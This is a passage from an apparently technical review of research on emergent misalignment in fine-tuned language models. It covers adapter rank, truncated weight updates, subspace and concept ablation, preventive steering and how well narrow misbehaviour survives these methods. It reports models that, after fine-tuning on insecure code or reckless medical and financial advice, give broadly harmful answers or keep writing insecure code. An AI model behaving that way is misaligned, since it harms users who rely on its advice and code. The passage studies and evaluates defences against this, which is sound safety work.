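The rank-1 adapter caused the most misalignment, the opposite of Gulati and Raval's trend. The data may explain part of the difference, since insecure code is covert while the stereotyped answers are openly harmful. Rank also affects how much a model learns in a given number of steps. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's answers were misaligned. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the rank-1 adapter again caused more misalignment, at 3.75% compared with 0.62%. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

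A rank-1 adapter also has rank 1 only within each matrix it changes. Drake and Eberstadt's standard adapters change every linear layer, and if this one did too, it could write along as many as 128 directions in the residual stream. The result shows that a very constrained update can misalign a 32-billion-parameter model, but not that removing one direction would repair it.

### The truncation experiment

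A fully fine-tuned model has no limit on its update rank, so Drake and Eberstadt tested how much of the update the misbehavior depends on. They took their bad-medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B and decomposed the change to each weight matrix. They then kept only the R largest terms,

ΔW_R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

and added this truncated change to the original weights. Misalignment returned gradually as R increased to 256, where it approached the full model's rate of about 22%. A model trained on good medical advice had almost no misaligned answers at any of the four values of R that they tried, from 1 to 64. Each point comes from 800 answers, and there was one training run for each kind of advice.

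Drake and Eberstadt call the medical update distributed and high-rank. This is fair compared with a rank-1 adapter, but 256 directions are only 5% of the 5,120 available in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Most of the update's directions seem unnecessary for the misalignment.

The experiment also does not show that all 256 terms are necessary, because the decomposition orders terms by size, not by their effect on behavior. If a single term carried all the misalignment but was the hundredth largest, misalignment would not appear until R reached 100. If several terms carried it, at different positions or in different matrices, it would return gradually as R increased. Even if 256 terms per matrix restore nearly the full rate, a better selection might do so with far fewer.

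Truncation also makes the update smaller, and a smaller update may cause less misalignment regardless of its directions. Researchers could test this by scaling each truncated update back up to its original size, or by keeping R randomly chosen terms instead of the largest. They could also delete only the R largest terms. If the model remained misaligned, the largest terms would be sufficient but not necessary, and the same misbehavior would have more than one source in the weights.

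The same method gave no clear answer for insecure code. The truncated updates caused misaligned answers at most 1.5% of the time, compared with up to 1.25% for updates from secure code. This is unsurprising because full fine-tuning on insecure code had caused almost no broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether the truncated code updates moved activations toward the persona direction. The cosine between the shift and that direction was negative at every rank, from about −0.12 at R = 1 to −0.08 for the full update, so the largest terms do not seem to contain a misaligned component that smaller terms cancel.

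Together, the medical result and the rank-1 adapter show how much the rank of an update depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning can spread an effect over many terms even when a much smaller update could produce a similar effect. Because the two results come from different data, they do not show how large an adapter would need to be to reproduce the medical model's 22%.

### Baselines for a rank estimate

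Altaf's experiments, published in October 2026, give a reason to distrust rank estimates that lack a baseline. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on several kinds of data, none intended to cause misalignment, and compared their weight updates with random matrices of the same shapes. The table gives each measure for Qwen2.5-0.5B as a percentage of the maximum possible rank. The instruction data consists of ordinary requests and answers, and the scrambled text is Wikipedia with the words in random order.

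| Measure | Instruction data | Scrambled text | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 74.5% | 92.8% |
| Number needed for 90% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 20.2% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The instruction update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the first measure, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by the stable rank. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail, like the second spectrum in the worked example. Someone who reported only the 97.3% could conclude that fine-tuning changes everything a little, while the stable rank alone could suggest a small, targeted change.

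Differing from noise is also a weak test. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, although it contains no coherent lesson. Updates from instruction data, Wikipedia and code were nearly equally concentrated. Altaf also found a typical-looking spectrum in the difference between two publicly released OLMo 2 models that turned out to be unrelated. Its stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for a real fine-tuning update.

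Numerical precision can distort the estimates too. Altaf's first runs stored the weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding erased small updates, leaving 77 to 98% of the weights unchanged. The apparent spectrum was an artifact of this rounding. Researchers should check for this problem before estimating the rank of a misaligned model's update.

The good-medical model would be the best baseline for the truncation experiment. It shows no misalignment at any tested rank, so truncation does not cause misaligned answers by itself. But this doesn't show whether harmful behavior returns more gradually than harmless behavior. To test that, researchers could measure how many terms it takes for the good-medical model to regain something harmless that it learned, such as the typical length or style of its answers. If that also took about 256 terms, the gradual return would be a general feature of full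 fine-tuning.

Activation shifts need the same kind of control. An informal 2026 analysis compared vectors for 48 to 200 roles, such as the assistant and an evil character, before and after fine-tuning in several model families. The average shift accounted for most of the change across roles, whereas independent random shifts would have about 1% in common. The same kind of shift appeared in a narrowly fine-tuned model that stayed aligned. A first direction that accounts for most of the variance is therefore not a sign of misalignment.

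After the researchers subtracted the common shift, the largest remaining component accounted for 17 to 54% of the remaining variance, compared with 1 to 3% under a matched null. Misalignment could depend on this smaller component, which an estimate based on the largest directions would miss. The common shift may also matter, since steering against it reduced misalignment in Qwen models, though not in Llama. Harmless fine-tuning produces a similar shift, so variance cannot show which part of the shift is harmful, but the shift could still affect behavior.

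### What a causal estimate requires

To measure the removal count, researchers have to remove directions and observe how the model behaves. They could ablate one direction and measure the share of misalignment that survives, then repeat this with two directions, three and so on. They would look for the smallest number k at which the share is close to zero and the edited model remains coherent and keeps its other abilities.

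Suppose that ablating 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 directions leaves 45%, 30%, 12%, 10% and 10% of the misalignment, while control ablations leave nearly all of it. About four directions would then carry most of the misalignment that ablation can remove. The last 10% would need a different explanation, such as fine-tuning having weakened a helpful feature, which ablation cannot restore.

The estimate of k depends on the order in which researchers add the directions. Ranking them by variance could put several harmless directions first and make k too high. A better method would rank them by their effect on behavior, using one set of questions to choose the directions and another to measure misalignment. It would also test removing them together. In the earlier example with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), removing either direction alone leaves half of the answers harmful, so testing each one separately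 would underestimate the effect of removing both.

The control directions should account for about as much activation variance as the directions being tested, which random subspaces rarely do. Directions from a harmless fine-tune on matched data would be especially useful controls. If removing them reduced misalignment just as much, the estimated dimension k would be the number of directions that fine-tuning changes in general.

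Researchers also have to state where they make the edit, because four directions at each of three layers could be the same four or as many as twelve different ones. The replacement value matters too, since setting the component to its average over aligned answers might require editing fewer directions than setting it to zero.

So far there are only isolated points on such a curve. Ablating one direction left about 46% of the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model. Ablating Nadaf's subspaces at three layers left about 64% in a smaller model with a different training method. Both figures are calculated without subtracting a floor. These points can't be joined into one curve, and more misalignment remained in the second case even though more directions were ablated.

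A direction that contributes only a little misalignment would be hard to detect even with a good design. When about 10% of answers are misaligned and each condition has 800 independent answers, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two edits is about 3 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 7,000 answers per condition, and more if answers to the same question are correlated. Drake and Eberstadt measured a 9.8% misalignment rate after their best-band ablation. Twelve directions that each accounted for 0.8 points could together explain nearly all of it, even though none had a detectable effect on its own.

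## Removing several directions at once

Subspace ablation removes several directions at once by setting an activation's components along all of them to zero. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing a subspace from a misaligned model after fine-tuning left about 64% of the misalignment in place, while removing the same subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment from forming.

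### The calculation

Subspace ablation has four steps:

1. Collect k directions, such as the mean-difference directions from several datasets or the top singular directions of a set of activation differences.
2. Replace them with k unit vectors that are at right angles to one another and span the same subspace. One way is to subtract from each direction its components along the earlier ones, then scale what is left to length 1.
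3. Make these unit vectors the columns of a matrix U. In Qwen2.5-14B, U has 5,120 rows and k columns.
4. At each chosen layer, replace every token's activation h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here Uᵀh is a list of k numbers, the components of h along the columns of U. Multiplying this list by U gives the part of h that lies in the subspace. Because the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, UᵀU is the identity matrix, so Uᵀh′ = Uᵀh − UᵀUUᵀh = 0. When U has a single column, the formula is the same as projection ablation.

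Step 2 matters because persona directions are often correlated. For example, a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. Removing a from the activation h = (5, 5, 2) gives (0, 5, 2), which still has a component of 4 along b. Removing that component gives (−2.4, 1.8, 2), but this reintroduces a component of −2.4 along a. Orthonormalizing the two directions first gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and ablating both leaves (0, 0, 2), which has no component along a or b.

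The size of the leftover depends on the cosine between a and b. Removing a left a vector of length 5 in the plane of a and b, and removing b then shortened it to 5 × 0.6 = 3. With a cosine of 0.8, it would have been 4. Alternating between the two removals shrinks the leftover further each time, so many passes would approach the correct result. Subtracting both components from the original activation at once is worse, because it twice removes the part that a and b share. The result would be (−4.2, −0.6, 2), which points away from a almost as strongly as the original pointed toward it.

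### Removal during and after fine-tuning

Nadaf ablated the persona subspaces at layers 18, 24 and 30. Each subspace has at most four directions, so each edit removes at most four directions per layer and 12 in total.

In the training experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and ablated the subspace at every token throughout training. The ablation also applied to the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, so earlier layers received no training signal through the removed directions. Nadaf then tested the model with the ablation off. In the other experiment, a published misaligned fine-tune of the same model generated answers with the ablation on.

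| When the ablation is on | No ablation | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| During fine-tuning only | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| After fine-tuning, while answering | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

Each misalignment rate is an average over 83 questions. The first row comes from 2,100 answers per condition over three training runs, and the second from 700 answers per condition. The reduction in the second row is 36.0%, but its confidence interval is wide.

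In the training experiment, the model gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 questions without ablation and to none with it. Ablation also raised the average coherence score from 85.9 to 96.3. The 95% interval for the 0.0% misalignment rate has no width because resampling a set of zeros always gives zero. Even if all 2,100 answers were independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In a single training run on extreme-sports advice, the misalignment rate was again 0.0% with ablation, compared with 25.9% without it.

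The 0.0% result in the first experiment shows that the model does not become misaligned when it can't use the subspace at those layers during training, but it does not show that an already misaligned model depends on the subspace in the same way. Only the second experiment measured residual misalignment, and most of the misalignment remained.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found a similar contrast in a model that had learned a behavior from training data that warned against it. Setting four SAE features to zero during generation left the behavior at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss on a programming test. The paper attributes the difference to redundant pathways that compensate for the missing features. But the features were chosen because they were more active in the relevant contexts, and the steering tests in GPT-4o and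 the open models showed that such features often have little effect on behavior. The behavior could also have stayed at 88% because these four were the wrong features to remove from the finished model.

### Two explanations for the remainder

The 64% that survived could reflect other routes to misaligned answers or a weak edit, and Nadaf's experiment can't tell these apart.

The edit may well be too weak, because the ablation changes the output of only three of the model's 48 layers. The layers between the edits can restore the misaligned component, and so can the 17 layers after the last edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoided this problem by ablating a single direction at all 80 layers of a model. The direction controlled a response mode that the paper calls derailing, which is not a product of harmful fine-tuning. The number of test items on which the model derailed fell from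 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the estimation and test items swapped. Some derailing survived ablation at every layer, so unedited layers don't always fully explain the behavior that remains.

Nadaf also ablated the subspace in a misaligned model built from a single steering direction, and found no misalignment in 2,800 answers. This suggests that a three-layer ablation can be strong enough to remove misalignment when all of it comes from one direction. The result is only weak evidence that the ordinary fine-tune has other routes to misalignment, because Nadaf's results table doesn't give the single-direction model's misalignment rate without ablation.

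Another reason to expect other routes is that Nadaf extracted the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, so it can't include directions that only became important during fine-tuning. Ablating Drake and Eberstadt's trait-based vector, which also came from an original model, likewise failed to repair the fine-tuned one. A simple next step would be to add the fine-tuned model's own mean-difference direction to U and see whether more than 36% disappears.

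Nadaf could nevertheless misalign the original model by adding only the subspace's leading direction at each of the three layers. The misalignment rate rose with the strength of the addition to 45.4%, with 98% of answers still coherent. Random vectors of the same size caused no misalignment over the same range of strengths. As with single features, adding a few directions can therefore be enough to misalign a model even when deleting them does not repair one.

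### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which also removes several directions during training. Unlike Nadaf's method, it needs a misaligned model to begin with:

1. Fine-tune a model on the harmful data in the usual way. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract their activations.
2. Find candidate directions in these differences, either with principal component analysis, which lists the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder.
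3. Read the passages in which each candidate is most active, and keep the candidates that seem to represent the unwanted concept. A person or another language model can do this.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again on the same data, ablating the chosen directions at every step.
5. Switch the ablation off and evaluate the new model.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, removing several directions at once reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. This would leave about 10% and 17% of the original rates. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of only 4.7% for the Coder model. From a similar starting point, a tenfold reduction would leave about 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the floor. Nadaf cautions that the tenfold figure is a round number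 that doesn't come from any single experiment, and that the results varied severalfold depending on whether the directions came from principal components or a sparse autoencoder.

Step 3 is essential. Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues ablated the leading principal components without interpreting them first, the misalignment disappeared but the model also failed to learn the intended task. The largest changes from fine-tuning include whatever the data is supposed to teach, so removing more of them isn't necessarily better. Adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked equally well and may be easier, so ablation is most useful when the training data can't be changed.

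A later comparison by Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Inoculation Adapters*, was less favorable. It tested several methods for learning a wanted trait without an unwanted one, such as learning to answer in French from harmful sports advice without becoming misaligned. In their version of concept ablation, a language model read the 20 passages that most activated each end of a candidate direction and scored the direction's relevance to the unwanted trait from 0 to 100. They ablated only directions that scored at least 70, up to five in each of three layers.

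Riché and colleagues ran nine tests in five model families, and four of the tests involved emergent misalignment. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, although the confidence intervals were wide. They took the activation differences from a separate LoRA that had learned only the unwanted trait. This could have made the directions more specific, but it could also have missed some that matter for the harmful data itself. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the tenfold reduction.

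Removing one direction during training can also help. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction in late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA. With the ablation off during testing, 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% after training with a random direction ablated. Over three training runs, the rate among coherent prose answers was 0.8% to 2.0% with the persona direction ablated and 5.1% to 10.0% with a random one. About a third of the misalignment remained in the first run, whereas none remained with Nadaf's subspace. The extra directions in the subspace might explain this difference, but so might the different model size, training data or layers.

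### The missing curve

None of these experiments shows how much each additional direction contributes. Riché and colleagues set a maximum number of directions instead of comparing different numbers, and Nadaf fixed the size of the subspace in advance. No published experiment seems to have removed one, two, four and more directions from a misaligned fine-tuned model as it answers and reported the misalignment at each step.

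Related experiments don't show what removing several directions at once would do. Gulati and Raval identified ten principal components in their misaligned vision-language model, but the repairs they tested were steering and further fine-tuning on harmless data. Both substantially reduced misalignment without eliminating it. Haseeb and Tahir replaced five attention heads, which is not the same as removing five directions because each head in Qwen2.5-3B can write to the residual stream along as many as 128 directions.

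A useful experiment would vary the number of directions and the number of edited layers separately. For example, researchers could ablate one, two and four directions in Nadaf's fine-tune at layers 18, 24 and 30, then repeat each ablation at every layer from 18 onward. They could go past four by adding directions from the fine-tuned model. If ablating four directions left 64% of the misalignment when applied at three layers but only 10% when applied at every layer from 18 onward, Nadaf's original edit was probably too weak. If editing more layers made little difference but adding new directions did, the model probably had other routes to misalignment.

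Persona directions can differ between layers, so researchers would ideally estimate a separate U for each layer and keep k the same. Otherwise, the curve could level off just because the directions no longer match the later layers.

### Costs of removing a subspace

Removing each additional direction can remove something useful as well as something harmful. Drake and Eberstadt's all-layer ablation made answers less coherent even with a single direction, so a curve for several directions would need to include coherence at every point. Nadaf does not report any side effects of ablating the subspace in the finished model, so it is hard to say whether a stronger edit would have done too much damage.

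The side effects of ablation during training are also uncertain. The answers in that experiment were highly coherent, but Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities or whether it could portray a bad character when asked. The model also lost the narrow behavior it was supposed to learn. The ablation may therefore have prevented the model from representing certain characters at all, instead of removing something specific to misalignment.

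The subspace also overlaps with the assistant direction, which may also be a problem. Ablating the subspace removes at least about a third of the assistant direction's squared length, since the average cosine is 0.565 and its square is 0.32. Misalignment might then fall simply because the model behaves less like an assistant and no longer gives advice in its usual way.

Nadaf tested this by making the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction before ablating the subspace. Each column u of U becomes u − (u·v)v, where v is the unit vector along the assistant direction, and the columns are orthonormalized again. Ablating this subspace leaves an activation's component along v unchanged. Training with the modified ablation still gave 0.0% misalignment and an average alignment score of 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary fine-tune. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the training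 result. Nadaf did not repeat the test on the finished model, so some of the 36.0% reduction there could still come from weakening the assistant direction.

### Choosing a fair control

Ablating a random subspace can remove far less of an activation than ablating a persona subspace with the same number of directions. On average, k random directions account for k/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.08% when k is 4. If the activation has length 100, ablating them removes a vector of length about 2.8. If the same activation has a component of 5 along each of four orthogonal persona directions, ablating those removes a vector of length √(4 × 5²) = 10, which has about 13 times the squared length.

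The 5% in this example is realistic. Nadaf planned to rely mainly on adding the subspace, not removing it, if the median component along every persona direction was below 5% of the typical activation length, but at least one direction reached that level. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it for all three training runs in the first experiment. Comparing those runs therefore measures how much training varies, but not how much the result depends on the choice of random directions.

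A better control than random directions would match the average of ‖Uᵀh‖², the squared length that the ablation removes, on the same questions and at the same layers. Scaling the random directions to the same length as the persona directions wouldn't achieve this, because projection ablation ignores a direction's length. Researchers could build this control from directions along which activations vary a lot in ordinary text, made perpendicular to the persona subspace. They should use several such subspaces, because any one of them could affect misalignment by coincidence.

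Nadaf's subspaces for writing style and topic would be good candidates for a control, since they lie mostly outside the persona subspace. Researchers could remove the remaining overlap and adjust the choice of directions until the subspaces hold equal amounts of the activation. If ablating writing style during fine-tuning also prevented misalignment, researchers could infer little about personas from the 0.0% rate. If it left the rate near 27%, the result would be much stronger evidence for the persona subspace than a random control can provide.

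## Narrow behavior that persists after broad misalignment is suppressed

A model that behaves well on general questions may still give bad advice or write insecure code in the domain of its training data. Several training methods produce models like this, but others suppress the narrow behavior too. Nadaf's projection during fine-tuning, for example, eliminated both the broad misalignment and the narrow behavior. This matters because a medical model could pass all eight of Betley and colleagues' questions and still give patients dangerous advice.

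Narrow misalignment can occur without broad misalignment because the fine-tuning data covers only one domain. A model that gives bad advice only about money can fit financial data as well as one that gives bad advice about everything. Soligo and colleagues, as described in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), explain that models usually become broadly misaligned because this takes a smaller weight update than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Blocking the general solution during training could therefore push the model toward the narrow one.

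A different learning schedule doesn't seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

### How researchers score narrow behavior

Studies measure narrow behavior in different ways, so their rates are not comparable:

- Ustaomeroglu and Qu use 30 to 100 held-out prompts from each training domain. An answer counts if it gives the kind of wrong advice that the domain's data teaches. They call the resulting rate in-domain adherence.
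- Kaczér and colleagues use 30 held-out questions per dataset and the usual thresholds for alignment and coherence.
- Nadaf also uses the judge's alignment score, but with a threshold of 50 for narrow behavior instead of 30.
- Drake and Eberstadt measure how often a model writes insecure code, either as a share of all its answers or as a share of its coherent code.

Narrow scores also need a baseline, especially for code. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 3.0% of coding questions, but a version trained on secure code did so 14.6% of the time. Some flawed code therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to write it.

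Narrow and broad misalignment can also be hard to tell apart. A model trained on reckless financial advice might recommend a terrible investment to someone who asks a general question about making money quickly. Nadaf excludes answers close to the training domain from the broad misalignment rate. Drake and Eberstadt do not exclude such answers, so some of the misalignment that survived ablation in their medical model could be bad medical advice in reply to general questions.

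### The trade-off in BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu prevented most broad misalignment, while mostly preserving the narrow behavior, by penalizing 20 selected SAE latents. They chose the latents using financial advice, then applied the penalty while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six target domains, most of them other kinds of advice. At one penalty strength, broad misalignment was 93% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and in-domain adherence was 4.14% lower. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. These figures are averages over the six domains and two training seeds.

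The first two percentages are relative, so if 80% of in-domain answers gave the intended bad advice after ordinary training, a 4.14% fall would leave about 77%.

On financial advice, a weak penalty reduced broad misalignment from 40% to 21% with almost no incoherence, and adherence stayed about the same. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced broad misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one reduced broad misalignment from 38% to 3% and kept incoherence near its original level.

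The 4.14% figure is imprecise, because a rate of 80% measured on 50 held-out prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. In one variant of the method, adherence rose by 40.37% while broad misalignment fell by 97.71%. There is no obvious reason why a penalty on misalignment latents would make a model give more bad advice. More likely, adherence started low in some domains, where a rise from 20% to 40% would count as a 100% increase. The experiments are still good evidence that most of the narrow behavior can survive, at least when training lasts for one pass through the data.

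### Persona vectors and harmless data during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defenses while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets. One defense, preventive steering, adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations throughout training and removes it afterward. Because the vector already pushes the activations toward the trait, training should change the weights less in that direction.

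Another defense adds 5% more training data, all of it harmless. The researchers choose examples whose answers are much less probable under misaligned models than under the aligned one, and they exclude refusals. None of these misaligned models was trained on the dataset being tested.

| Training data | Measure | No defense | Persona vector | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
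| | Narrow | 51.6% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Medical advice | Broad | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| | Narrow | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.4% |
| Legal advice | Broad | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| | Narrow | 22.7% | 3.9% | 21.7% |
| Security advice | Broad | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| | Narrow | 16.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |

Preventive steering removed at least 93% of the broad misalignment in every case, but its effect on narrow behavior varied widely. Nearly all of the insecure coding remained, compared with 57% of the bad medical advice, 37% of the bad security advice and 17% of the bad legal advice. The steered models' answers were more coherent, so incoherence does not explain these reductions.

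The harmless data removed about as much broad misalignment as preventive steering did, and it left the narrow behavior intact on all four datasets. A model can therefore keep giving bad advice without being broadly misaligned, so the loss of narrow behavior under preventive steering comes from the method rather than from an unbreakable link between the two behaviors. Each rate comes from a single training run, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern.

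### Insecure code with little broad misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code are similar, but their evidence about narrow behavior is weaker. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment. By the end of training, 10.8% of the model's answers contained insecure code. However, the figure for the same model trained on secure code was 9.7%, and that figure had been as high as 17.2% earlier in training.

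These rates appear to come from code the models wrote in reply to the eight general questions, which don't ask for code. The difference is clearer when counting only coherent code. Over three training seeds, 19.5% of it was insecure after training on insecure code, compared with 13.7% for the secure-code control. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the narrow behavior, though the measured effect is modest.

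Drake and Eberstadt greatly reduced broad misalignment by ablating the persona direction during LoRA training, a method they call persona-orthogonal fine-tuning. In the first training run, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was still insecure, compared with 10.4% when they ablated a random direction instead.

They conclude that the model kept its narrow skill. The two rates are close, but without a matching secure-code model it is unclear how much of either reflects learning. Both are also far below ordinary LoRA's 27.8% on a separate test of 816 coding answers, so they probably come from a different set of questions. Scores for the persona-ablated model on that coding test would be much more informative.

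That test did show a drop in insecure code under inoculation, which changes the training prompts so that the bad behavior looks legitimate. Here the prompts presented the insecure code as part of an authorized security exercise. Broad misalignment fell to 0.0% in all three training runs, and the share of coherent code that was insecure fell from 26–28% to 10–11%. The model also wrote coherent code more often, so it had not simply become worse at coding.

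Gemma-2-27B, a model from a different family, gives a simpler example of narrow misbehavior without a clear rise in broad misalignment. After training on insecure code, it wrote insecure code about 21% of the time on 51 coding prompts, compared with about 10% for its control. Its broad misalignment rate was 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Narrow behavior that disappears too

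Nadaf's training-time projection removed the narrow behavior along with the broad misalignment. After ordinary training on risky financial advice, about 90% of the scored answers to financial questions were reckless (a narrow adherence of 0.902). When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, adherence fell to 0.000. Nadaf had set a 5-point limit on this drop before the experiment.

Nadaf does not count this as an independent observation because both rates depend on the same alignment score. Any edit that raises alignment scores everywhere will reduce both. The model did stop giving reckless financial advice, but the score can't show whether it failed to learn this behavior or became better aligned in general.

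The controls are inconclusive. A model trained on harmless data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but its intended behavior was to give aligned answers, so higher alignment scores could not lower its adherence. Adherence stayed at 0.894 after the removal of a random subspace, but this did not reduce broad misalignment. None of Nadaf's interventions substantially raised alignment while preserving the narrow behavior.

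The nature of the task may explain this. A reckless financial adviser is already a kind of misaligned character, so reckless advice could be part of the same disposition that produces harmful answers elsewhere. Removing that disposition would remove the advice too. Insecure code may depend on it less, because a model can learn particular coding mistakes without taking on a reckless character. This explanation fits Kaczér and colleagues' finding that the persona vector left insecure coding intact but weakened all three kinds of bad advice.

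A related experiment supports the other possibility, that the projection prevents the model from representing bad characters at all. During fine-tuning, Nadaf blocked weight changes along eight directions shared by misaligned models, then measured how strongly the model preferred text that convincingly portrays a bad author when the prompt asks for it. The preference fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, but it was 9.56 when random directions were blocked instead. Broad misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so the restricted model lost much of its ability to play a bad character without becoming much safer.

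A measure that doesn't depend on alignment would help distinguish these explanations. For example, researchers could check whether the model's financial answers contain the particular errors in the training data, regardless of how harmful the judge rates them.

### Distance and capacity

Why does insecure code cause broad misalignment under some training methods but not others? Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on two things. One is distance, meaning how far the natural solution to the training task lies from general misalignment inside the model. The other is capacity, meaning how freely the training method can change the model. There are then two routes to broad misalignment:

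- **A shortcut for distant tasks.** Insecure code is far from general misalignment. A low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for it, so training strengthens the existing persona direction, which happens to make insecure code somewhat more likely. Full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism and doesn't need the persona.
- **A direct route for nearby tasks.** Bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment. Learning it leads to broad misalignment even when the method has plenty of capacity.

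The main evidence for the role of capacity comes from a series of LoRA runs on insecure code. As rank increased from 1 to 64, broad misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code rose from 1.4% to 5.4% of all answers. The larger adapter seems to have learned the narrow behavior better while picking up less of the broad misalignment.

The model with the rank-64 adapter produced more insecure code than the one with the rank-1 adapter because it wrote code more often. Among coherent code answers, the insecure share was nearly the same, at 10.3% for rank 1 and 10.2% for rank 64. Dividing the rates shows that about 14% of the rank-1 model's answers were coherent code, compared with about 53% of the rank-64 model's.

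Training loss is better evidence that rank 64 learned more than rank 1, since it ended at 0.145 for rank 64 and 0.198 for rank 1. Within LoRA, Drake and Eberstadt define capacity as the combination of rank and amount of training. Full fine-tuning ended at a higher loss than LoRA under the same training script, yet still caused almost no broad misalignment, so it does not simply extend this scale to higher capacity.

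Two further experiments rule out simple alternative explanations for the low rate of broad misalignment under full fine-tuning. A smaller weight update should bring the misalignment back if full fine-tuning avoided the persona only because its update was so large. Drake and Eberstadt penalized distance from the original weights, but the broad misalignment rate never exceeded 1.12%, even when the penalty was strong enough to eliminate insecure code. They also checked eight points during full fine-tuning, in case the model became misaligned early and recovered later, and the rate was never above 0.75%.

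A more direct test of the shortcut idea measured how the training loss changes when activations move toward the persona direction. In the original chat model, this movement reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. The slope was −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction, so much of the reduction was not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only about −0.004, which suggests that the persona no longer helped the model fit the data.

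Four fully fine-tuned models also ranked in the same order by the size of this slope as by their rate of broad misalignment. The slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. With only four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

Distance is the weakest part of the account because Drake and Eberstadt's direct geometric measure barely distinguishes medical advice from code. They therefore treat distance as an intuition and rely on the loss slopes instead. Wang and colleagues also found that wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, but they attribute this to how they generated the advice data, not to anything special about code.

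The account did correctly predict that LoRA training on bad medical advice would cause broad misalignment. This was an easy test, because earlier LoRA models trained on the same kind of data were already known to be misaligned.

GPT-4o is harder for this account to explain, because fine-tuning it on insecure code does cause broad misalignment. OpenAI has not said whether that fine-tuning changes every weight. If it does, the account holds only if insecure code is closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. The account is difficult to refute if this distance can be chosen separately for each model.

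Most of the evidence comes from one model family, and some of it, including the result for every rank on the ladder, comes from single training runs. The ladder's pattern didn't appear in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still describes the reason for broad generalization as an open question.

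The account also can't fully explain when narrow behavior survives. It implies that insecure code should be easier to separate from broad misalignment than bad advice is, and Kaczér and colleagues found this with the persona vector. But BLOCK-EM and the selected harmless data both preserved bad advice, so a narrow behavior can be separated from broad misalignment even when the two are close.

### Narrow behavior after ablation in a finished model

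Almost all of these measurements come from interventions during training, when the model can still learn another way to produce the narrow behavior. It can't do so when an ablation is applied after training, so any narrow behavior that remains must come from mechanisms the model already has.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever the sum of two signals exceeds 2. One signal comes from the persona direction and is 3 on every question. The other is specific to finance and is zero on other topics. Ablating the persona direction stops harmful answers to general questions. If the finance signal is 3, the model still gives harmful financial advice, but if it is only 1, that advice stops too. In a model like this, the narrow behavior should therefore survive at least as well as the broad behavior, and how much better it survives depends on the strength of the finance signal.

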